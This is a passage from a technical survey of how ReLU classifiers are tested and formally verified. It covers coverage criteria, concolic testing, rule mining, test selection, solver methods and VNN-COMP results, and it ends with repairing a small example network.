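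With $\tau = 0$, neuron coverage is the share of ReLUs that at least one test switches on. The 10,000 MNIST test images reached a neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three classifiers of handwritten digits, so a large test set can fail to activate many units.

Full neuron coverage can be very easy to reach in a small network. In the four-triangle network, the single input $(0.8, 0.6)$ switches on both units, so a test set containing only that input has 100% neuron coverage. It reveals none of the errors, because the network classifies that input correctly under the rule "class A if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.125".

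Stricter criteria are based on combinations of unit states. Sign-sign coverage requires, for each pair of units in adjacent layers, two inputs between which both units change state while the rest of the earlier unit's layer stays the same. This tests whether the earlier unit can affect the later one on its own. A network with four layers of 16 units has $3 \times 16 \times 16 = 768$ pairs of units to cover, compared with 64 individual units and about 5 million regions in the five-input networks counted earlier.

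In the six-region network, where $t$ follows $h_1$ and $h_2$, the inputs $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.5, 0.55)$ and $(0.6, 0.2)$ are enough for full sign-sign coverage. Only $h_2$ and $t$ change state between the first and second inputs, and only $h_1$ and $t$ change state between the first and third. The network classifies all three correctly. Even one test in every region could miss the errors, because the misclassified inputs fill only about a quarter of the right triangle.

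Other criteria use the size of a unit's output as well as its state. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them:

| Criterion | What the tests should do for each unit |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of $k$ sections of its output range on the training data |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push its output above and below that range |
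| Strong neuron activation coverage | Push its output above that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make it one of the $k$ most active units in its layer |

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* that covering every complete activation pattern is infeasible for a practical network. It would also do little to guide the choice of tests, because almost every new image would produce a new pattern.

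### One round of concolic testing

Concolic testing alternates between running the network on concrete inputs and solving for new ones. Sun and colleagues' tool, DeepConcolic, uses this method for neuron coverage.

1. Start with one input and a list of all the hidden units.
2. Run the network on every test so far and cross off the units that are on for at least one of them.
3. Among the remaining units, find the one that comes closest to switching on, and the test for which it does so. A scaling factor for each layer makes the preactivations comparable.
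4. Use an LP to find the nearest input that switches this unit on while every unit in the earlier layers keeps its state.
5. Keep the new input if it is close enough to an input whose class is known. Otherwise, try another candidate until the time allowed for this unit runs out.
6. When no more units can be covered, compare the predicted class of each test with the known class of its nearest labelled input. A mismatch counts as an adversarial example.

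Step 4 fixes the states of the earlier layers, so it searches only one piece of the input space and can fail even if the unit switches on in another piece.

In the six-region network, suppose the loop starts at $(0.5, 0.55)$, which belongs to class B, and can change each coordinate by at most 0.05. Only $h_1$ is on at this input. The preactivations of $h_2$ and $t$ are $-0.05$ and $-0.15$, so the loop tries to turn on $h_2$ first because its preactivation is closer to zero (ignoring the scaling factor). If we require a preactivation of at least 0.01, the nearest solution is $(0.53, 0.52)$. To turn on $t$, the loop returns to the starting input, keeps $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off, and finds $(0.54, 0.59)$.

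All three units are now covered, and the network puts the last input in class A. The nearest labelled input is in class B, so step 6 reports a failure. But the last input's coordinates add up to 1.13, so the true rule also puts it in class A. The loop has reported a correct prediction as an error and stopped without testing the misclassified triangle.

Such false alarms should be rarer with images, because a tiny change to an image seldom alters the right answer. But Sun and colleagues' experiments allowed larger changes. Every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or up to 100 pixels could change by any amount.

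### What the generated tests found

DeepConcolic reached neuron coverage of 96% to 98% on an MNIST classifier and 85% to 99% on a CIFAR-10 classifier, depending on how it measured the distance between images. DeepXplore reached 81% to 83% on MNIST and 78% to 83% on CIFAR-10. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun and colleagues allowed DeepConcolic up to 12 hours per run.

The next table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that DeepConcolic found under three criteria. "Pixel size" limits the largest change to any pixel, and "pixel count" limits how many pixels change.

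| Criterion | MNIST, pixel size | CIFAR-10, pixel size | MNIST, pixel count | CIFAR-10, pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Some of these examples differ from the original by a single pixel, or by one grey level per pixel, so the tool clearly finds real weaknesses. But the stricter sign-sign criterion had the lowest rates, and changing the distance measure moved the MNIST rate for neuron coverage from 14% to 0.5%. (The rows are not strictly comparable, because the runs for the last two criteria started from 1,000 images and covered only some of the units.)

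To know whether coverage helped, we would need to compare it with an equally long search that ignores coverage. Sun and colleagues compared their tool with random testing only on a different task, finding pairs of nearby images with very different outputs. For one MNIST image, their search, which did not use activation patterns, found a ratio of output change to input change of 10.38, while the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23.

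*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-guided testing finds failures mostly because it searches for adversarial examples. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the small cells that coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. A tool that makes small changes to images and checks for a new class will therefore find failures almost anywhere it searches. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) considers concolic testing limited because it targets the states of single units, which describe a network's behaviour only superficially.

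### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested more directly the assumption that higher neuron coverage gives better tests. They modified existing adversarial attacks by adding a term that rewards more diverse activations, which raises coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular predicted classes.

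This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the coverage themselves. But it concerns generated images, so it does not show whether coverage could help someone choose which ordinary photographs to label.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which higher coverage was not always associated with a better model.

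Activating a new unit is only weakly analogous to running a new statement in a program. A programmer writes a statement for a particular case, and a mistake in it can stay harmless until that case occurs. But a network's regions all share the same weights, so a test that activates a new unit mostly reuses weights that earlier tests have exercised. The new unit may also activate in a combination that no realistic input produces, and then its effect on the class hardly matters.

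### Taking the distribution into account

Defenders of coverage can reply that on/off states are too crude and that a better criterion would work. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of a layer's units vary and how they vary together. For a layer of $m$ units, it is

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(i,j)|,$$

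where $\mathrm{cov}(i,j)$ is the covariance of the outputs of units $i$ and $j$ over the tests. The network's score is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the older criteria.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when we add tests. If a unit outputs 10 and $-10$ on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and $-5$ lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that do not raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs 5 and $-5$ come first, the final score is 62.5 instead of 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below on ImageNet.

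The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. The last layer accounted for at least 89% of the score in every network. On/off criteria, by contrast, have a maximum because they count targets from a fixed list, and adding a test never lowers the count because a covered target stays covered.

Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues decided that NLC was better. One of Yuan and colleagues' checks assumed that a good criterion should score an ordinary test set above a set of slightly altered images that the network still classifies as before. Kim and colleagues ran both kinds of test set on 101 mutants, which are copies of a network built or trained with a deliberate fault. A test set "kills" a mutant if it reveals a clear difference from the original network. The ordinary images killed 44 mutants and the altered ones killed 46. This difference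 is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

Kim and colleagues accept that maximising NLC could still be a sensible goal for a program that generates tests, and they consider Yuan and colleagues' experiment on this use well designed.

Kim and colleagues report that researchers studying coverage have concentrated on adversarial examples and hardly looked at ordinary misclassified inputs. There is also no comprehensive collection of real faults to test on. So as of 2026, there is little evidence on whether any coverage criterion helps to find the errors that a classifier makes on ordinary data.

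### Rules mined from on/off states

We can also look for parts of patterns that always lead to the same prediction. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) search for rules such as "if units 2 and 7 are on and unit 4 is off, the network predicts class 6". The other units can be in any state. A rule's support is the number of inputs in a dataset that match it.

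The method learns these rules with a decision tree.

1. Run the network on a dataset. For each input, record the on/off states of one layer and the predicted class.
2. Train a decision tree to predict that class from the states. Each node tests one unit, so every path from the root to a leaf is a rule.
3. Discard any rule with an exception in the dataset.
4. Sort the remaining rules by support and, if a guarantee is needed, ask a solver to prove them for all inputs. If the solver finds an exception, add more units to the rule and try again.

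In the four-triangle network, a decision tree would learn the rule "if $h_1$ is off, predict B". This rule uses a single bit to cover the left and bottom triangles, and it holds for every input in them.

Rules on a later layer can cover far more inputs than complete patterns do. Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 inputs to study one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six layers of 50 units. A single rule on the fifth layer, for the advice "clear of conflict", covered about 109,000 inputs. To prove a rule based on this one, they had to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 units. They also proved 3,600 rules that fix the unit states in the earlier layers too, so that each rule describes a convex set. Together these rules covered 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 each.

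On a small MNIST classifier with ten layers of ten units, rules on the seventh layer covered 5,333 images for the digit 0 and 5,145 for the digit 6, while a complete pattern for one 9 covered only that image. (Two other reported supports, 19,962 images for the digit 0 and 18,735 for the digit 1, are hard to believe, because the training set has only about 6,000 images of each digit.)

Gopinath and colleagues also used rules as a shortcut in a larger digit classifier. When an image matched a rule at an early layer, the program returned the rule's class without running the remaining layers. With rules that were at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images, the shortcut reduced running time by 22% but lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which means about 70% more errors.

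These rules predict which class the network will output, and that class may be incorrect. They are most directly useful for testing when a solver tries to prove a rule and finds an exception, which is an input that matches the rule but that the network assigns to a different class. This input may be an adversarial example.

Gopinath and colleagues also started from a known error, a handwritten 1 that the network read as a 2. They extracted a rule from its activation pattern and used an LP to find a range for each pixel such that any image within the ranges still matches the rule. The network labels every such image a 2, so one failure yields many similar ones for a developer to inspect or use in retraining. A person still has to check that the images look like 1s, and the method needs a known error to start from.

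We could instead train the tree on whether each prediction was right or wrong. In the four-triangle network, the tree would pick out "$h_1$ and $h_2$ both on", which contains all the errors. But the network classifies three quarters of that region correctly, so we would discard the rule in step 3. If we kept it as a warning, most alarms would be false, much like those of the pattern monitor. A solver also couldn't prove such a rule without a specification of the correct class.

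The later tool *Prophecy* (2025) applies rule mining to more kinds of model, including a first investigation of vision-language models, which process images and text together. Its developers leave a thorough study of vision-language models to future work.

### Choosing tests without regions

Labelling is often the most expensive part of testing, so a selection method should find as many failures as possible per label. The simplest methods use only the class probabilities $p_c$. For example, DeepGini picks the inputs with the highest value of $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is large when the network spreads its probability over several classes.

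TopoMap, a tool by De Vita and colleagues, groups inputs without using the network being tested. It compresses the inputs to fewer numbers and clusters them, trying several methods for each step. To choose between the resulting maps, it trains a separate network to recognise the clusters and keeps the map whose hardest pair of clusters is easiest to tell apart. For MNIST, this gave 90 clusters, many of which grouped digits by style as well as by value.

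De Vita and colleagues then tested whether a few clusters were enough to kill a mutant. They counted an input as contributing if the mutant misclassified it more often than the original network did over 20 training runs. They started with the cluster that had the largest share of contributing inputs and added clusters until the mutant was killed. On average over six datasets, this took about 9% of the test inputs, while the same number of randomly chosen inputs killed the mutant 65% of the time.

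The comparison is unfair to random selection because De Vita and colleagues ranked the clusters after finding out which inputs exposed the fault, and kept adding clusters until they succeeded. A tester with unlabelled inputs would not know which cluster to start with. The result shows that a fault's effects are concentrated in some clusters, but not that TopoMap can find those clusters in advance.

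They also ran DeepGini on MNIST with the same number of inputs. The table separates mutants that the full test set can kill from those it cannot.

| Selection | Contributing inputs, killable mutants | Killed | Contributing inputs, other mutants | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoMap, ranked in hindsight | 25% | 100% | 5% | 93% |
| DeepGini | 45% | 70% | 17% | 8% |
| Random | 9% | 42% | 1% | 4% |

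DeepGini found nearly twice as many contributing inputs per test as TopoMap on the killable mutants, even though TopoMap's clusters benefited from hindsight. De Vita and colleagues call the gap relatively small and recommend TopoMap when testers cannot see inside the network. But DeepGini needs only the class probabilities, which many otherwise closed systems provide.

TopoMap killed more mutants, but De Vita and colleagues added clusters until each mutant was dead, so they rightly do not compare the methods on that measure. DeepGini's inputs may also kill fewer mutants because they are hard for the original network to classify. The original network's accuracy on them would then vary between training runs, which makes a mutant's extra errors harder to detect.

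For ordinary errors, De Vita and colleagues compared TopoMap with DeepHyperion, which arranges inputs by features that people define, such as the brightness or slant of a digit. They scored each map by its impurity, which is zero when misclassified digits are perfectly separated from the rest. TopoMap did better on three classifiers and DeepHyperion on the other three. Most scores were close to zero, partly because errors are rare. If a network misclassifies 1% of its inputs, the impurity is only 0.02 even when the errors are spread evenly over the map.

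De Vita and colleagues did not test a method based on activation patterns. In the nearest comparison, by Ji and colleagues, a pattern-based score ranked ordinary errors about as well as entropy did. Patterns might still help to vary the tests, because the most uncertain inputs could all show the same kind of mistake. To find out, we could choose one set of images by uncertainty alone and another of the same size by uncertainty within groups of similar patterns, label both sets, and count the failures and the mutants killed in each.

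## Searching regions with solvers for wrong outputs

Tests can only reveal failures, but a solver can sometimes prove that none remain in a limited part of the input space. Given a box of inputs, for example, it returns either an input in the box that gets the wrong class or a proof that no such input exists.

### One linear program per region

Suppose every input in a box $B$ should get class $c$. The network fails somewhere in the box if another class $j$ scores at least as high as $c$. Inside one region all the scores are affine, so the lead of $c$ over $j$ is affine too:

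$$m_j(x) = (V_c - V_j)\,x + (a_c - a_j).$$

Here $V_c$ and $a_c$ are the effective weights and the constant for class $c$. Linear inequalities define both the region and the box, so an LP finds the smallest lead:

$$\text{minimise } m_j(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in B, \quad \sigma_i f_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every hidden unit } i.$$

As in the neighbour search, $f_i$ is the preactivation of unit $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its on/off sign. If the minimum is zero or less, the LP's solution is a counterexample. If the minimum is positive for every other class and every region that meets the box, the box contains no failures. With ten classes, this takes nine LPs per region.

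*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) searches for wrong outputs by moving from one linear region to the next. This works when few regions meet the box of inputs being checked, but even small networks can have millions of regions.

No known method is fast in every case. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) notes that the general problem is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes test problems that show why. Edoardo Manino designed them by turning logical formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, which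 no known method can do.

### Bounding and splitting

Solvers cope by ruling out many regions at once. They first work out how far each unit's preactivation can vary over the box. If the inputs to a layer lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the preactivation $g_i$ lies between

$$\underline{g}_i = b_i + \sum_j \min(W_{ij}l_j,\ W_{ij}u_j) \quad \text{and} \quad \overline{g}_i = b_i + \sum_j \max(W_{ij}l_j,\ W_{ij}u_j).$$

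Replacing any negative bound with zero gives the range of the unit's output, which is the input range for the next layer. If $\underline{g}_i \ge 0$, the unit is on throughout the box, and if $\overline{g}_i \le 0$, it is off throughout. Only the remaining units can divide the box into several regions.

In the box where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0.6 and 1, every input belongs to class A under the rule "class A if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.125", so the four-triangle network's score $s = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.25$ should always be positive. The preactivation of $h_1$ lies between 0.2 and 1, so $h_1$ is always on. The preactivation of $h_2$ lies between $-0.4$ and 0.4, so $h_2$ can be on or off.

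The simplest bound on the score combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which gives $0.4 - 0.4 - 0.25 = -0.25$. This bound is inconclusive because no single input has both values. The smallest $h_1$ occurs at $(0.6, 0.6)$ and the largest $h_2$ occurs at $(1, 0.6)$.

We can do better by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. For an undecided unit, the output $h = \max(0, g)$ never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range:

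$$h \le \frac{\overline{g}\,(g - \underline{g})}{\overline{g} - \underline{g}}.$$

For $h_2$ this gives $h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.2$. Since $h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ throughout the box, the score is at least $1.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 - 2.45$. The minimum of this bound is $-0.05$, at $(0.6, 0.6)$, which is closer to a proof but still not one. The real score at this point is 0.15, so it is not a counterexample either.

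The next step is to split on $h_2$. For any undecided unit $i$,

$$\min_{x \in B} m(x) = \min\Big(\min_{x \in B,\ g_i(x) \ge 0} m(x),\ \min_{x \in B,\ g_i(x) \le 0} m(x)\Big).$$

With $h_2$ on, the score is $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2.25$. With $h_2$ off, it is $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.25$. Both scores have a minimum of 0.15, so the network makes no mistakes in this box.

For larger networks, the same procedure is called branch and bound:

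1. Compute a lower bound on the lead of the correct class over the current branch.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the branch and all the regions in it.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the bound is lowest. If the network gets it wrong, stop and return it.
4. If not, split on an undecided unit and repeat the steps for both halves.

A branch with 20 undecided units can contain up to a million regions, and a single bound may rule them all out.

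The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds by passing linear inequalities through the layers on a graphics processor, which is much faster than solving an LP for every branch. An undecided ReLU also satisfies $h \ge \alpha g$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts these slopes to tighten the bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition that removes parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample. On one family of control problems, this addition reduced the total running time by more than half.

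### On/off states as binary variables

A general-purpose optimiser can do the same search if we describe each undecided unit with a binary variable $z$, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, give the standard encoding:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge g, \qquad h \le g - \underline{g}\,(1 - z), \qquad h \le \overline{g}\,z, \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}.$$

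Setting $z = 1$ forces $h = g$, and $z = 0$ forces $h = 0$. A complete choice of $z$ values is an activation pattern, so the allowed choices correspond to the regions in the box. The problem is now a mixed-integer program, an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers.

If we let $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary LP. For $h_2$ in the example, the last two inequalities give the upper bound $h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.2$, the same line as before. Fixing $z$ at 0 or 1 also gives the same split as before, so the encoding mainly changes which software solves the problem.

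Loose bounds make this relaxation weak, and Plate and colleagues note that interval bounds can grow exponentially from layer to layer. An optimiser can tighten them by solving two extra LPs per unit, one for each bound. Even so, Plate and colleagues say that the best general-purpose optimisers handle only fairly small networks with a few hidden layers.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette describe each unit more tightly by considering all its inputs together instead of only the range of $g$. For a ReLU with $n$ nonzero weights, this can require up to $2^n$ inequalities, so their method adds inequalities only when the current solution violates them. Tighter descriptions shorten an exact search and help verifiers that solve only the relaxed LP, which are fast but often fail to prove true claims.

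The difficulty depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. The Relusplitter benchmark in the 2026 competition rewrites networks to compute the same function with more undecided units. α,β-CROWN still answered all 120 of its questions, some of which are about the original networks, but the simpler tool Bright answered only 68%.

According to Plate and colleagues, penalising large weights during training leaves fewer undecided units, which can make the search easier, while dropout can make the resulting problems harder. Their own method reduces the number of regions after training by shifting biases and merging similar units. In a chemical engineering problem, this cut solving time by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. The method is less useful for finding errors, because it slightly changes the function the network computes, so a proof about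 the reduced network does not apply to the original.

### Following every path exactly

In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) list the regions, but only those inside the box. They run the network on a whole set of inputs at once. At each unit, if the preactivation is positive for some inputs in the current set and negative for others, the program splits the set in two and continues with each part. At the end, it checks whether any output set contains a forbidden output.

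In the box from the example, $h_1$ causes no split and $h_2$ causes one, so the program follows two paths instead of the maximum of four.

The program stores each set as a polytope $P$ and an affine map $c + G\alpha$ from points $\alpha$ in $P$ to the values in the current layer. Splitting a set adds an inequality to $P$, and passing it through a layer changes only $c$ and $G$. For a network with five inputs, the polytope therefore stays five-dimensional even when a layer has 50 units, which keeps the linear programs small.

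Unlike branch and bound, this basic method follows every path to the end, even when a rough bound could rule out a whole group of paths. Bak's later tool, nnenum, adds such bounds.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, has become the standard test for these methods. Its designers compressed a 2-gigabyte table that assigned advice to each situation into 45 small networks totaling 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, one for each piece of advice. The compression is not exact, so someone has to check that the networks still give sensible advice.

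The benchmark includes ten properties for this purpose. One requires the network to advise a turn if the two aircraft are approaching head-on. The usual test set applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network, for a total of 186 checks.

The original verification took between seconds and days per question, and some runs never finished. By 2020, Bak and colleagues could answer all 180 questions about properties 1 to 4 in under ten minutes each on a laptop. Their program was sometimes more than 100 times faster than an earlier one based on the same idea.

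The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 questions, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN usually took about 0.3 seconds to find a counterexample and under three seconds to finish a proof, though one proof took 12.9 seconds. It ran on a cloud machine with a graphics processor, so part of the improvement since 2020 is due to hardware.

Of the 47 counterexamples, 39 come from a single block of 45 questions. If the list follows the order of the properties, this block tests property 2, which 39 of the 45 networks violate. These failures seem to share one cause, such as the training procedure or a property that is too strict. The violating inputs that the solver finds don't show which explanation is right.

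Splitting on units may not be the best strategy for networks with so few inputs. PyRAT, one of the three tools that answered everything, can cut the input box into smaller boxes for small networks, and it splits on ReLU states mainly in larger ones. A small enough box has few undecided units, so its bounds are tight without an explicit list of regions.

### Current network sizes and solve rates

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, up from 16 benchmarks in 2025. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

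The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
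| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the questions about it are. The VGG16 questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, and a small enough change leaves most units decided. By contrast, α,β-CROWN answered only 63% of the questions in a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provable. That benchmark deliberately includes many questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer within 1,000 seconds, so neither this figure nor the one for VGG16 is typical of image classifiers.

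These percentages are also not error rates, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a simple bound could already prove safe, and some others include only questions their designers found interesting.

Solvers can also bound curved functions, so they work on small vision transformers, which have no exact linear regions. On these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. This is hard to believe, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The competition checks every counterexample by running the network, but accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a counterexample.

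Among other solvers, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Wrong answers can come from ordinary bugs, or from rounding when two scores are nearly tied. Rounding can also make a region search miss thin regions. Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Trying the likeliest branch first

The search can stop at the first counterexample, so checking regions in a good order can save a lot of work. Suppose the box in the four-triangle network is instead $0.65 \le x_1 \le 0.95$ and $0.5 \le x_2 \le 0.8$. All its inputs still belong to class A. Again, $h_1$ is always on and $h_2$ is undecided.

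With $h_2$ off, the smallest score is 0.35. With $h_2$ on, it is $-0.10$, at the counterexample $(0.65, 0.5)$. A solver that tries the "on" branch first needs one LP instead of two. It could choose this order heuristically from the weights, since $h_2$ has a weight of $-1$ in the score and switching it on lowers class A's lead.

Eager falsification, which Xingwu Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this idea to the wrong classes. For a handwritten 4, the solver has nine separate questions to answer, each asking whether the network classifies some image in the box as a particular wrong digit. The method uses rough bounds to estimate which question is most likely to have a counterexample, and solves that one first. If the network classifies some image in the box as a 9, the solver may not have to check the other eight digits. ACT draws on this method and on others that choose the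 most promising branch within each question.

Bak and colleagues tested a much simpler change to the order. Their program can either advance all paths together, layer by layer, or follow one path to its end before starting the next. With a ten-minute limit, it resolved about 90 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions using the first strategy and about 120 using the second. The gain came mainly from networks that violated the property. When there was no violation, both strategies took about the same time because the program had to rule out every path either way.

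### Gradient attacks

We can often find a counterexample without a solver. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from an input in the box and computes the gradient, which is how much each input number affects the lead of the correct class. It takes a small step that lowers the lead, moves the input back into the box if necessary, and repeats. Inside one region, the gradient is the difference between two rows of effective weights.

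The box with the counterexample has its centre at $(0.8, 0.65)$, where the gradient of the score is $(1, 3)$. Lowering both coordinates as far as the box allows gives $(0.65, 0.5)$, the same failure the LP found.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without ever splitting. The next table compares it with α,β-CROWN to show how well this simple approach works.

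| Questions | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole main track | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. (Its zero for CIFAR-100 is unsurprising, because the designers had removed the images that simple bounds could handle.) Branch and bound therefore adds fairly little to a gradient attack for collecting failures. Several complete solvers also search for counterexamples with attacks or samples before attempting a proof.

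An attack can still miss failures. In the left triangle of the unit square, the score is constant, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no search direction. SoundnessBench, a competition benchmark, contains counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The benchmark's networks are artificial, but they show why a failed attack doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples.

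SobolBox samples points spread evenly over the box and improves the most promising ones. It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples, more than SuperSimple. When it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, and two of its answers on a benchmark of image generators were wrong.

Plate and colleagues describe a method, developed by Tong and colleagues, that combines attacks with a search through linear regions. It solves an LP in the current region, moves to a neighbouring region that improves the result, and stops when no neighbour does. Tong and colleagues reported that it scaled better than mixed-integer solvers and still found good solutions. But like PGD, it can stop too early, so it cannot rule out failures either.

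### What a proof covers

Most questions in the competition concern robustness around an image whose class is known. On CIFAR-10, each pixel can typically change by at most 1/255 or 2/255 of the full brightness range. A proof for one image covers only the box of images within that limit, and another photograph of the same object will almost certainly lie outside it.

Konstantin Kaulen's results compare ordinary errors with robustness failures for a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 2/255. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images.

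| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Network misclassifies the original image | 1,646 |
| Original is correct, but a counterexample exists nearby | 1,092 |
| Solver ran out of time | 658 |
| Proof that the whole box gets the correct class | 6,604 |

Finding the 1,646 ordinary errors required only the labels and one run of the network per image, not the solver. On TinyImageNet, a similar network was only 41% accurate, so there were about twice as many ordinary errors as proofs.

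We also can't find ordinary errors by running a solver on unlabelled images. If the network classifies an untidy 4 and every other image in the box as a 9, the solver will prove that the prediction is stable, even though it is wrong.

Some specifications cover more than the neighbourhood of a labelled example. The ACAS Xu properties apply to whole ranges of flight situations, and a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems covers every state within set limits. A database index is an even better example because the correct output is known. The network predicts where a record is stored, and a solver can prove that the prediction is never off by more than a set amount. This guarantee covers ordinary errors, but it requires knowing the right answer throughout the input range.

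Newer specifications can also compare several runs of a network. For example, a monotonicity rule requires that raising an input never lowers the output. The 2026 competition had 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu, and solvers found a counterexample for each. But like the bank's fairness rule, a monotonicity rule can reveal only inconsistency.

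## Tracing a faulty region to its cause and repairing it

Once tests or a solver have shown where a network fails, we still have to find out why and decide what to change. In the four-triangle network, all the errors under the rule "class A if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.125" lie in the right triangle, where both units are on. This narrows the search for the fault but doesn't identify which weight is wrong.

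### Repairing the example network

The network's score is $s = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.25$. Changing only the weight on $h_2$, from $-1$ to 0, corrects every error. The score becomes $2h_1 - 0.25$, which is positive exactly when $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.125.

| Triangle | Score before | Score after | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2.25$ | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.25$ | all the misclassified inputs |
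| top | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.25$ | the same | none |
| bottom | $-x_1 + x_2 - 0.25$ | $-0.25$ | none |
| left | $-0.25$ | the same | none |

The edit also changes the scores in the bottom triangle, where there were no errors, because $h_2$ is on there too. At $(0.6, 0.2)$, for example, the score rises from $-0.65$ to $-0.25$. The label is still B, but B's softmax probability falls from 66% to 56%. A system that sent every prediction below 60% to a person would now send this one.

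In a large network, a unit is on in an enormous number of regions, and an edit to its weights can affect all of them. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that editing only a few weights does not limit the effect on the function the network computes.

Other edits give exactly the same repaired function. Lowering the bias of $h_2$ from 0 to $-1$ keeps $h_2$ off throughout the square, and so does setting both of its incoming weights to zero. A successful repair therefore shows that an edit is sufficient to remove the failures. It does not show that the edited weight was the original mistake, or why training produced that weight.

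### The smallest edit can do the most damage

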